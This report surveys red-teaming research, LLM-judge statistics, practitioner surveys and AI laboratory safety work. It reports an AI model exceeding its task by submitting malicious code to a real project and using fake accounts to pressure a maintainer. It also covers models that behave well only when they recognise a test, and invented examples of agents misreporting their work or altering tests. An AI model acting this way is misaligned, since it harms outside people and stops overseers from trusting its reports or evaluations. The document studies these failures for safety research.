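Red teaming is easier to compare across the two settings because there are separate studies of each. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of prompts for red teaming. All had a background in computer science, fifteen were PhD students, and only three came from industry. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about jobs but good evidence about what people learn to do in universities.

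Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, often to make their results comparable with earlier papers. Comparability is a good reason in research, but reusing a collection means accepting someone else's definition of harm. One participant found that a collection with over 100 harmful actions consisted largely of the same few actions reworded. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with how their creators had labelled them. Others wrote prompts from scratch or collected real conversations, which takes more work but can reflect how people use a particular product.

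Twenty participants saw red teaming as finding as many different successful attacks as possible. Nineteen tested only a single message and reply, although a customer might talk to a chatbot for an hour. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science. A PhD student could therefore become very good at finding a model's weaknesses without having to consider whom those weaknesses would hurt.

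Participants had doubts about model judges too. Judges could give the same answer different scores, good ones were expensive, and one participant thought researchers did too little to test a judge before relying on it. But participants often had little choice but to use them. A competition that one participant helped run produced more than two million conversations, too many for people to read. Eight participants used some human evaluation, mostly without clear criteria for choosing the evaluators.

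For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, ten of them at technology companies. At a large social media platform, each member of a four-person team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and the team's discussions stayed within those keywords. Ren and colleagues contrast this with more systematic work in universities, though they give only one person as an example of each. If the contrast is typical, a graduate who has learned to decide what to test may join a company where someone else makes that decision.

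Company red teamers often tested just before release, when it was too late to change much, and few drew on research about users. In some companies the same people looked for weaknesses and worked on fixing them, which academic red teaming doesn't always teach. Of 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available.

Microsoft has published the most detailed company account. By October 2024 its AI red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues advise starting from what could happen to people and working backwards to the weaknesses that would allow it. The same model is much riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

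Several of the lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues concern gaps in academic training. Much research on attacks uses mathematical methods that need full access to a model, but they found that simple methods often worked as well or better. The weakness may also lie outside the model. In one product it was outdated video software, which a graduate who knows only how to test models would probably have missed.

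They also distinguish benchmarking, which measures harms already defined and makes it easy to compare models, from red teaming, which can find harms no one has defined yet. Some of these affect people who aren't trying to misuse the model. The team has tested how chatbots respond to someone who is grieving or considering self-harm, and is developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Model judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

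Microsoft's red team finds problems and the product teams fix them, so red team members have to describe a problem well enough for someone else to fix it. For one family of models, the company alternated testing and repairs over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of the problems they found were fixed, which would be the best evidence that the work made products safer.

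### From a research benchmark to a product test

In an invented example, a graduate who has learned to score models on 500 medical exam questions now has to test an online pharmacy's chatbot. The work has six steps: naming the harm, sampling realistic cases, writing a scoring rule, checking the judge's scores against people's, setting a threshold, and rerunning the test after each change.

"Medical accuracy" is too broad, so a better harm to measure would be telling a customer that a medicine or dose is safe for them when a pharmacist would say it isn't. Researchers learn to turn broad ideas into things they can measure, and that skill carries over directly to engineering jobs. The graduate must learn which harms matter most for this business and its customers by talking to pharmacists and reading complaints. The organisations that Fuletra and You interviewed began with whatever uncertainty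 had the greatest consequences. For some this was safety, and for others it was whether anyone would use the product.

Next the graduate needs realistic cases. Exam questions contain all the relevant facts and little else, while a customer might misspell a medicine's name and mention being pregnant only in the fifth message. The graduate's knowledge of sampling carries over. A random sample of conversations shows how often the chatbot fails, and a separate set of difficult cases shows how it handles rare but dangerous situations. If one conversation in 200 is about medicines in pregnancy, a random sample of 400 will contain only about two. The graduate still has to learn how to get permission to use private conversations, remove personal details and work out who is missing from the records, such as people who gave up on the chatbot after one message.

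The scoring rule has to define what counts as unsafe when there is no answer key. Some researchers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had trouble with responses that began with a refusal and then gave harmful information. A pharmacy would have its own hard cases, such as a correct dose without an important warning. Social scientists and people who label data for machine learning know how to write such rules, have two people apply them separately, and revise them where the two disagree. But simple agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If two pharmacists each mark two conversations out of 100 as unsafe, and choose different ones, they agree on 96% of the conversations but on none of the failures.

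### Checking the judge against people

Pharmacists can't read everything, so the graduate sets up a model judge. It flags 80% of unsafe conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). The judge flags 60 of 1,000 conversations, or 6%.

It would be a mistake to report that 6% of conversations are unsafe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

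true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pharmacy, this gives (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%. So about 13 of the 1,000 conversations are unsafe, and the judge flags 80% of them, or about 11. It also flags 5% of the 987 safe conversations, or about 49. About 49 of the 60 flags are therefore false.

This happens because real failures are rare, as with the guardrail whose blocked requests were mostly harmless. Research test sets often contain many more bad examples. If half the conversations in one were unsafe, 94% of this judge's flags would be correct. Epidemiology students learn this from screening for rare diseases, so their training may transfer unusually well.

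The corrected figure is also very uncertain. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the formula would give a true rate of zero, and if it were 96%, the formula would give 2.6%. Suppose the pharmacists had labelled 200 safe and 50 unsafe conversations, and the judge had got 190 and 40 of them right. Lee and colleagues' method, which allows for errors in estimating the judge's accuracy, would then give a 95% interval from 0% to about 5.5%, which is too wide to help much in deciding whether to launch.

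The pharmacists could instead read 400 conversations chosen at random. If they found six failures, the estimate would be 1.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.2%. This estimate is better than the one from the judge and much simpler to explain to a manager. The team would need over six times as many human labels to get an equally precise estimate through the judge, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of conversations.

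Lee and colleagues show that a judge is most likely to beat human labels alone when about half of the answers are bad, and only if the judge is accurate enough. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A team that wants to know the rate of a rare failure should therefore often just have people read a random sample.

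The judge is still useful for finding failures to fix. If the pharmacists read the 60 flagged conversations, they will find about 11 unsafe ones, whereas 60 random conversations would contain about one. They should also read some that the judge passed, since it misses a fifth of the failures. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied sent answers to experts when their judge had low confidence and checked a random sample of the others.

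### Setting a threshold and rerunning the test

Statistics can show how sure the pharmacy should be about its failure rate, but not what rate is acceptable. That depends on how badly customers could be hurt and what they would do without the chatbot. The graduate has to learn who in the company can set the acceptable rate, and should get that person's decision before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to choose a threshold the product already meets.

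If the limit were 2%, six failures in 400 would be below it, but the interval goes up to 3.2%, so the result wouldn't show that the chatbot is safe enough. If the observed rate stayed at 1.5%, the pharmacists would have to read about 3,000 conversations to bring the top of the interval down to 2%. Fixing the most common failure and testing again might take less work. The team should also agree in advance what will happen if the product fails, which would have spared the participant with the groundedness score an awkward conversation.

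A research evaluation often ends when the paper comes out, but a product keeps changing. The pharmacy may edit its instructions or documents, and the company that supplies the model may replace it. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model could break a working system, so some teams kept older models running. Researchers who write code that others can rerun will be used to repeating an evaluation after such changes. They will also know to hold back some test cases, because a team that keeps fixing mistakes in the same 400 conversations will eventually have a chatbot that does well on those but perhaps not on others.

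The judge also needs rechecking, though this is less obvious. Suppose a new version of the chatbot writes more clearly, so the judge wrongly flags 3.5% of safe conversations instead of 5%. In total, it now flags 55 conversations in 1,000 instead of 60. With the old specificity, the formula suggests that the true rate has halved from 1.3% to 0.7%, but using the new specificity shows that it has doubled to 2.6%.

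Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Reusing one set of human labels for two models made the better model look worse, with high confidence. Fiedler measures a judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. After a major change, the pharmacists should therefore label a new sample before anyone compares the two versions, and the team needs to budget for their time.

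## Surveys of practitioners' concerns and company safeguards

A team's tests depend on what its members worry about. In surveys, people who build or manage AI products mostly mention wrong answers, data leaks, bias and unreliable behaviour. Alignment researchers also study models that deceive people, cheat on tests or behave well only when they notice they are being tested. The difference in concerns may be smaller than it looks, because few surveys have given practitioners a chance to mention deception.

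### What downstream developers worry about

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 16 people who build software on existing models. The researchers turned the interviewees' answers into a survey, which 86 developers completed on Prolific. They also used the interviewees' concerns to sort 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. A case could match more than one concern.

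| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (1–5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
| Risks in the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |
| Unsafe storage or handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
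| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset, to suit a particular product.

The three concerns that developers rated lowest appear in the most incidents, but this doesn't mean that developers have their priorities backwards. The average ratings are all within 0.35 points of each other, and few people would tell a researcher that preventing irresponsible use is unimportant. Developers may also be worrying about causes while the database records effects, since journalists can report that a chatbot insulted someone without being able to see the training data that made it do so.

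Irresponsible use typically involves people relying too much on a system, as when a company lets software decide whom to lay off without anyone checking. A warning or a required human review could prevent some of these cases, even though a developer may see them as the customer's fault.

### Where awareness stops short of action

Gao and colleagues also asked developers how often they took eight precautions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). Ensuring data quality and following security practices scored highest, at about 3.25. Keeping clear documentation (2.93) and collecting users' feedback about safety (2.86) scored lowest, and about 13% of respondents never collected such feedback. Developers tested more often for bad behaviour by the model (3.22) than for misuse (2.94).

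The researchers conclude that developers do too little before they choose a model. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing, but only five described reading about a model's safety or robustness, and three described examining a dataset. Eight relied on the companies that supplied their models or tools to have followed safe practices. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on what 16 people mentioned, because the survey left out practices that fewer than half of them had raised. So the survey also doesn't show how many developers filter a model's inputs and outputs, a practice seven interviewees mentioned.

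Nine of the 16 had PhDs, so at least six of the 13 who didn't mention examining a dataset must have had PhDs. A research degree evidently doesn't guarantee the habit, even though checking where data came from is a basic research skill.

Developers' survey answers don't show whether they lack knowledge or opportunity. Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge made safety work harder, 83% that they had too few staff, and 74% that they lacked money or time. Respondents agreed with nearly every problem listed, so small differences between these figures mean little.

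The interviews show more clearly how much the workplace matters. One developer's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while another developer's small team had only a verbal agreement not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. Even if both developers knew equally well how to protect data, only the first would have to do it.

According to Prégent and Grinbaum, respondents to a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris had uneven confidence across their professional tasks and found it particularly hard to turn ethics requirements into design measures. They wanted to learn by doing, with realistic, complex cases and concrete tools. Prégent and Grinbaum report the direction of these results but not their size, and they offer their own training course as a response.

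Prégent and Grinbaum write that practitioners can feel fairly confident about recognising the relevant requirements, but people in their pilots struggled to do so. An engineer who asks only for help with design might therefore also need help recognising the requirements.

### How different groups rank values

Practitioners' priorities differ from the public's. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people in the United States to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After removing inattentive respondents, they had answers from 516 people in a sample matched to the US population, 607 crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) and 140 AI practitioners, most of them recruited through Twitter.

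The public chose safety most often, at 76%, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety or performance and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity. When they judged particular systems, such as one that predicts disease from medical records, practitioners rated most values as less important than the public did, but the differences were under half a point on a five-point scale.

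This isn't evidence that practitioners don't care about alignment. Jakesch and colleagues defined a safe system as one that works reliably and whose developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm, which is closer to ordinary product safety than to worries about deceptive models. The practitioners were also more liberal than the public (52% compared with 26%), and the researchers estimate that this explains about 27% of the gap in views on fairness.

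Respondents who were familiar with user research rated most values as more important, while familiarity with machine learning was not clearly linked to their ratings. Learning to study users might make people care more about these values, or people who already care about them may be drawn to user research. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that we can learn little from a ranking about how people reason when values conflict.

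Privacy ranks near the top of most rankings, but not always first. In *AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of practitioners and lawmakers, it came third with 69.7% support, behind transparency and accountability. Pant and colleagues asked 100 practitioners how familiar they were with different principles, and privacy was the most familiar. But someone might know a lot about privacy without being concerned about it, for example because the law requires their employer to train them in it.

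*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) summarises another of Pant and colleagues' findings. Practitioners with PhDs reported more awareness of AI ethics, but the main influences on awareness were workplace policies, personal interest and media coverage. University may therefore matter less than the association with PhDs suggests.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, about three-quarters of whom had experience developing AI. Familiarity with ethics principles varied more among people in the same role than between roles, so a company can't judge whether someone understands fairness by whether they are a product manager or a developer.

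### What companies report

Surveys of companies cover far more organisations, but the respondents are usually senior managers. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed executives at 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. Nearly all had annual revenue of at least $500 million, and each had identified AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years.

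The executives selected the AI risks that were relevant to their company. They most often chose privacy and data governance (51%), followed by cybersecurity (47%) and reliability (45%). Only 29% chose fairness, which practitioners in Jakesch and colleagues' study had valued highly. An executive can think that fairness is important in general but irrelevant to software that predicts when a machine will break down.

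Reuel and colleagues then scored each company on its organisational measures, such as policies and training, and its operational ones, such as red teaming and methods for reducing bias. Nine percent of companies reached the top level for organisational measures, but only 0.8% did for operational ones, and none did for both. They take this as evidence that companies are better at planning than at carrying out their plans.

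The scoring exaggerates the difference. Companies received partial credit for organisational measures that were still developing, but no credit for operational measures unless they were fully in place. A company that had half-implemented every measure could score 50 out of 100 on organisational measures and zero on operational ones. The average operational score of about 35 is more informative than the difference, because it suggests that companies had fully introduced roughly a third of the safeguards they were asked about for the risks they considered relevant.

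More recently, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the share of respondents who considered each risk relevant with the share whose organisations were actively reducing it.

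| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively reduced | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |

The gap is larger for autonomous or unintended actions than for privacy or intellectual property, where McKinsey describes it as especially pronounced. Of the risks listed, autonomous or unintended actions are also the closest to what alignment researchers study. The option was new in the latest survey, so there is no earlier data to show whether companies are catching up.

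When asked about the main obstacles to responsible AI, 59% of respondents chose gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51% a year earlier, while 48% chose limited resources and 14% a lack of executive support. These results support more training, though perhaps less strongly than they appear to, because people who make decisions about governance or investment may find it easier to notice what their staff don't know than to admit that they have given them too little time.

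### Why an executive's answer is weak evidence about engineers

An executive who says that the company red-teams its products may be right that a policy exists, but the policy protects customers only if engineers know about it, have time to follow it and can do the work well. One person is unlikely to know whether this is true of every team in a large company. Executives also have a reason to make their company look good, even in an anonymous survey, and Reuel and colleagues list this bias among their study's limitations.

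People in different jobs also describe different safeguards. In Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer's survey, managers often mentioned setting guidelines and training employees, while developers mentioned checking a model's outputs and its performance for different populations. Information security staff focused on encryption and access control. A survey of managers will therefore find many guidelines even if no one checks the outputs.

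Executives and developers seem to disagree about staffing too. About 20% of the companies in Reuel and colleagues' survey reported having too few people with the technical skills to reduce AI risks, whereas 83% of the developers in Gao and colleagues' survey agreed that a lack of staff was a problem. The questions and companies were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Engineers can also exaggerate their own diligence. Records would be better evidence than either group's answers. For example, a researcher could look at how many products had a completed safety test before launch and how often a bad result led to a change.

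### How alignment researchers' concerns compare

Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers and product teams to rank the same list of risks. The two groups may also be using different words for some of the same events, as these invented examples illustrate.

| What alignment researchers study | Example | How a product team might record it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | An AI agent tells a pharmacist that it checked for drug interactions when it didn't | Wrong answer |
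| Gaming of tests | A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests changes the tests instead | Unreliable code |
| Noticing a test | A chatbot refuses dangerous requests in artificial-looking tests but answers real ones | Harmful output |

The label matters because it affects what the team does next. If the pharmacy's staff think the agent made an ordinary mistake, they might give it a better drug database, which wouldn't help if the agent never uses the database. They would need to compare the agent's report of its actions with a log of what it did.

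We can't tell from the evidence how often practitioners worry about risks such as deceptive models. Gao and colleagues let interviewees define safety for themselves, but steered them back when they strayed to topics such as superintelligence replacing humans. The list of concerns also had no category for deception, so the researchers would have had to classify a deceptive model as unreliable behaviour or harmful output. Developers' failure to mention deception in a study like this is therefore only weak evidence that they aren't concerned about it.

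### Neglect or lack of control

If product teams do pay less attention to deception and test awareness, they may be neglecting rare but severe risks, and a company can have a financial reason to neglect them. For example, a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $1 billion of harm, mostly to people outside the company, has an expected harm of $100,000 a year. If the company is worth $50 million and can't lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year. Its managers could therefore understand the risk perfectly and still spend far too little on preventing it.

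Another possible explanation is that teams concentrate on harms they can see and control. A bank can correct a chatbot that quotes the wrong interest rate, but it usually can't retrain the model to be more honest. Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Developers rated risks in the original training data almost as highly as risks in fine-tuning data (4.52 and 4.56). But nine interviewees described improving the quality of their data, mostly the fine-tuning data they controlled. Only three described examining a dataset's contents for risks. Lack of control seems to have limited developers' actions more than their concerns.

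Both explanations are probably partly true. Lack of control can't fully explain why developers test less for misuse than for bad behaviour by the model, because they can decide who uses their product and what it allows. In Reuel and colleagues' survey, 88% of organisations thought that the companies that develop the underlying models were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. This makes sense for deception, which is easier to reduce during training, but less so for harms that depend on the product, since the model's developer may not know that a pharmacy is using it to advise pregnant customers.

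Developers who rely on a supplier also need good information from it. In Gao and colleagues' survey, respondents agreed most strongly that poor documentation of models and datasets and a lack of staff were problems, with both scoring 4.26 out of 5. Many developers therefore depend on safety work they can't check.

Someone with alignment training could still do useful work in a downstream job without access to the model's internals. They could compare an agent's claims with its logs, or write test cases that look like real customers' requests, so that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests.

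### Harms that research evaluations miss

*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) argues that safety evaluations focus on models in isolation and neglect harms that arise when people use them. In earlier work, De Miguel Velazquez and colleagues found that 69% of real-world AI harms occurred in interactions between people and AI, but fewer than 10% of safety evaluations covered such harms. For example, a model can score nearly perfectly on a medical benchmark but be much less accurate when the public uses it.

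The large gap between 69% and 10% doesn't mean that 69% of evaluations should be about interaction. Records of past incidents can't include disasters that haven't happened yet, and some of those are worth testing for in advance. The 69% figure also depends heavily on definitions. Gao and colleagues attributed 31% of the incidents they studied to irresponsible or unintended use, a narrower category than harm from interaction.

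Still, alignment courses could easily leave out the skill described in the criticism. A student who has only sent prompts to a model and scored the replies won't have seen how people misunderstand a correct answer. At the pharmacy, a tester could watch 20 customers use the chatbot and then ask each one what dose they would take.

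## What AI laboratories report about safety work, and how much of it AI now does

Frontier laboratories can examine and retrain their own models, so people who join them can use more of their alignment training than people at a downstream developer can. System cards and incident reports describe some of this work in detail. But laboratories choose what they publish and can easily leave out a test that was badly designed or that nobody acted on. These documents are good evidence that somebody at the company uses a skill, but poor evidence of how often or how well.

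### Alignment tests in a system card

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models have followed, but this card has an alignment assessment of about 90 pages. Two online summaries of it, *Section 4a* and *Section 4b*, list tests that require most of the nine alignment skills.

| Test | What it involves | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot use | People use early versions and report bad behaviour | Noticing and explaining problems |
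| Reward hacking | Looking for cases in training where the model scored well without doing the task properly | Experimental design |
| Automated behavioural audit | Other models put it through 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios | Building evaluations, checking model judges |
| External testing | Outside organisations test the model | Red teaming, explaining findings |
| Case studies | Close examination of destructive actions, honesty, invented facts and adherence to Anthropic's principles for Claude | Ethical analysis, writing scoring rules |
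| Self-preference | Checking whether the model favours text that it thinks Claude wrote | Experimental design |
| Safeguard evasion | Measuring how well the model could get around safety measures if it tried | Red teaming, software engineering |
| Analysis of internals | Studying what happens inside the model when it misbehaves | Interpretability |

The self-preference test is a good example of direct transfer from academic training, because anyone who has run a controlled experiment at university could have designed it. Laboratories often use one model to judge another from the same family, so favouritism could make a bad model look good. The test checks whether a model rates transcripts differently when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, telling Mythos Preview this changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller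 model, showed measurable favouritism.

### Whether the tests affected release

It is hard to connect any one of these tests to a release decision, because a good score doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough. *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

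The tests may have had more effect before the model was finished. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. This suggests that Anthropic found and reduced problems, although further training might have reduced some of them anyway.

Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. Many automated tests can run in a day, but people can't read the results in that time. One person spending five minutes on each of 2,300 transcripts would need about 190 hours. A review this short therefore has to rely heavily on model judges, and on someone having checked those judges beforehand.

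Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses test results. It gives four reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the assessments weren't critical for models at the level of Mythos Preview, because such models seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, a moderately bad result might not have changed the decision.

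Smaller fixes are easier to trace. In a later system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It dealt with them largely by changing its chat service's system prompt, and left retraining for future releases. A downstream developer could have made the same kind of fix.

A laboratory may release a model despite a bad safety test result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked people outside the task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI still released it. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so OpenAI may have thought the filters were enough protection.

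### Investigating an incident by replaying it

During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff discovered the incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems, not through an alignment evaluation. A review of 122 test runs then found ten in which a model had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

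AISI's test design was partly responsible. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' filters off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some tasks also mistakenly put the intended solution route off limits. Someone who builds evaluations for capable agents therefore needs to know some information security.

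The investigation that followed relied much more on research training. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so one explanation was that it believed they were simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the scenario with different information.

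On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can process only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then used the edited summaries in two ways:

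- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

The edited and unedited summaries differed only in the added information, so any difference in results beyond chance variation must come from that information. An engineer uses the same logic when giving a chatbot the correct document by hand to check whether the document search caused an error.

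With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

If a mistaken belief about the maintainer had been driving the attack, correcting it should have made attacks less common. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on with the task. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so one can't tell from the file whether the maintainer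 was a human or an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the idea that the maintainer was simulated.

### What the replays could not establish

The point at which an investigator changes the information also seems to matter. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the results of Anthropic's own replays. From early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% if Anthropic had edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in 5% if the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

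Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum. This fits AISI's results, because AISI began its replays just before the malicious submission. But the early edits changed the model's own reasoning, while the late ones changed what it could see about its targets, and a model may give more weight to a warning that appears to be its own. Anthropic could separate the effect of timing from the effect of content by inserting the same sentence at several points.

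Replays also can't show what in the model's training caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about training to check this. They relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. An edited summary can contradict itself because it still describes the plan to attack, and Mythos 5 commented on such contradictions in one of the published excerpts.

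The wording of the questions also affected the results. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Survey researchers would expect wording to have this effect, and their training could help in designing such questions.

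### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the incident was isolated. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and examined the reasons models gave when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
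| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. A tester who reported only the percentages would miss this.

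Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overestimate how often it would attack real people.

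The laboratory's own tests have the same weakness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, a model released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internals suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

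Researchers could run the same scenarios with more or fewer signs of a test and see whether bad behaviour increases as the signs disappear. A student could design this experiment, but building a simulation that a frontier model doesn't recognise is a hard engineering problem. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay results because the model recognised the simulation too often.

### Measurements of AI doing research and engineering

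AI models did much of the labour in both investigations. They simulated the internet, ran the scenarios and sorted the transcripts, while people decided what to test and what counted as an invalid justification. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't fully check its model classifiers by hand.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

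| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents therefore seem to be weak at production engineering, a skill employers say graduates also lack. But serving a frontier model to millions of people is unusually difficult, so the 25% is weak evidence about ordinary software jobs. It may also rise soon, since success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

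The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The share of all research that agents could do would be lower if researchers kept the hardest tasks for themselves. The rate could also understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve.

Even a high success rate may not save much time if failures are hard to spot. Suppose an agent monitors 100 training runs and gets 21 wrong. A person has to deal with only those 21 if each mistake sets off an obvious alarm, but has to check all 100 if the mistakes look just like the successes.

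Anthropic's figures instead measure code output. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer's daily output of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures don't show how useful the code is, or whether engineers write less of it by hand than they used to. At 45 times the 2024 output, engineers would still write 4.5 times the 2024 amount by hand if Claude wrote 90% of the code, but less than half the 2024 amount if it wrote 99%.

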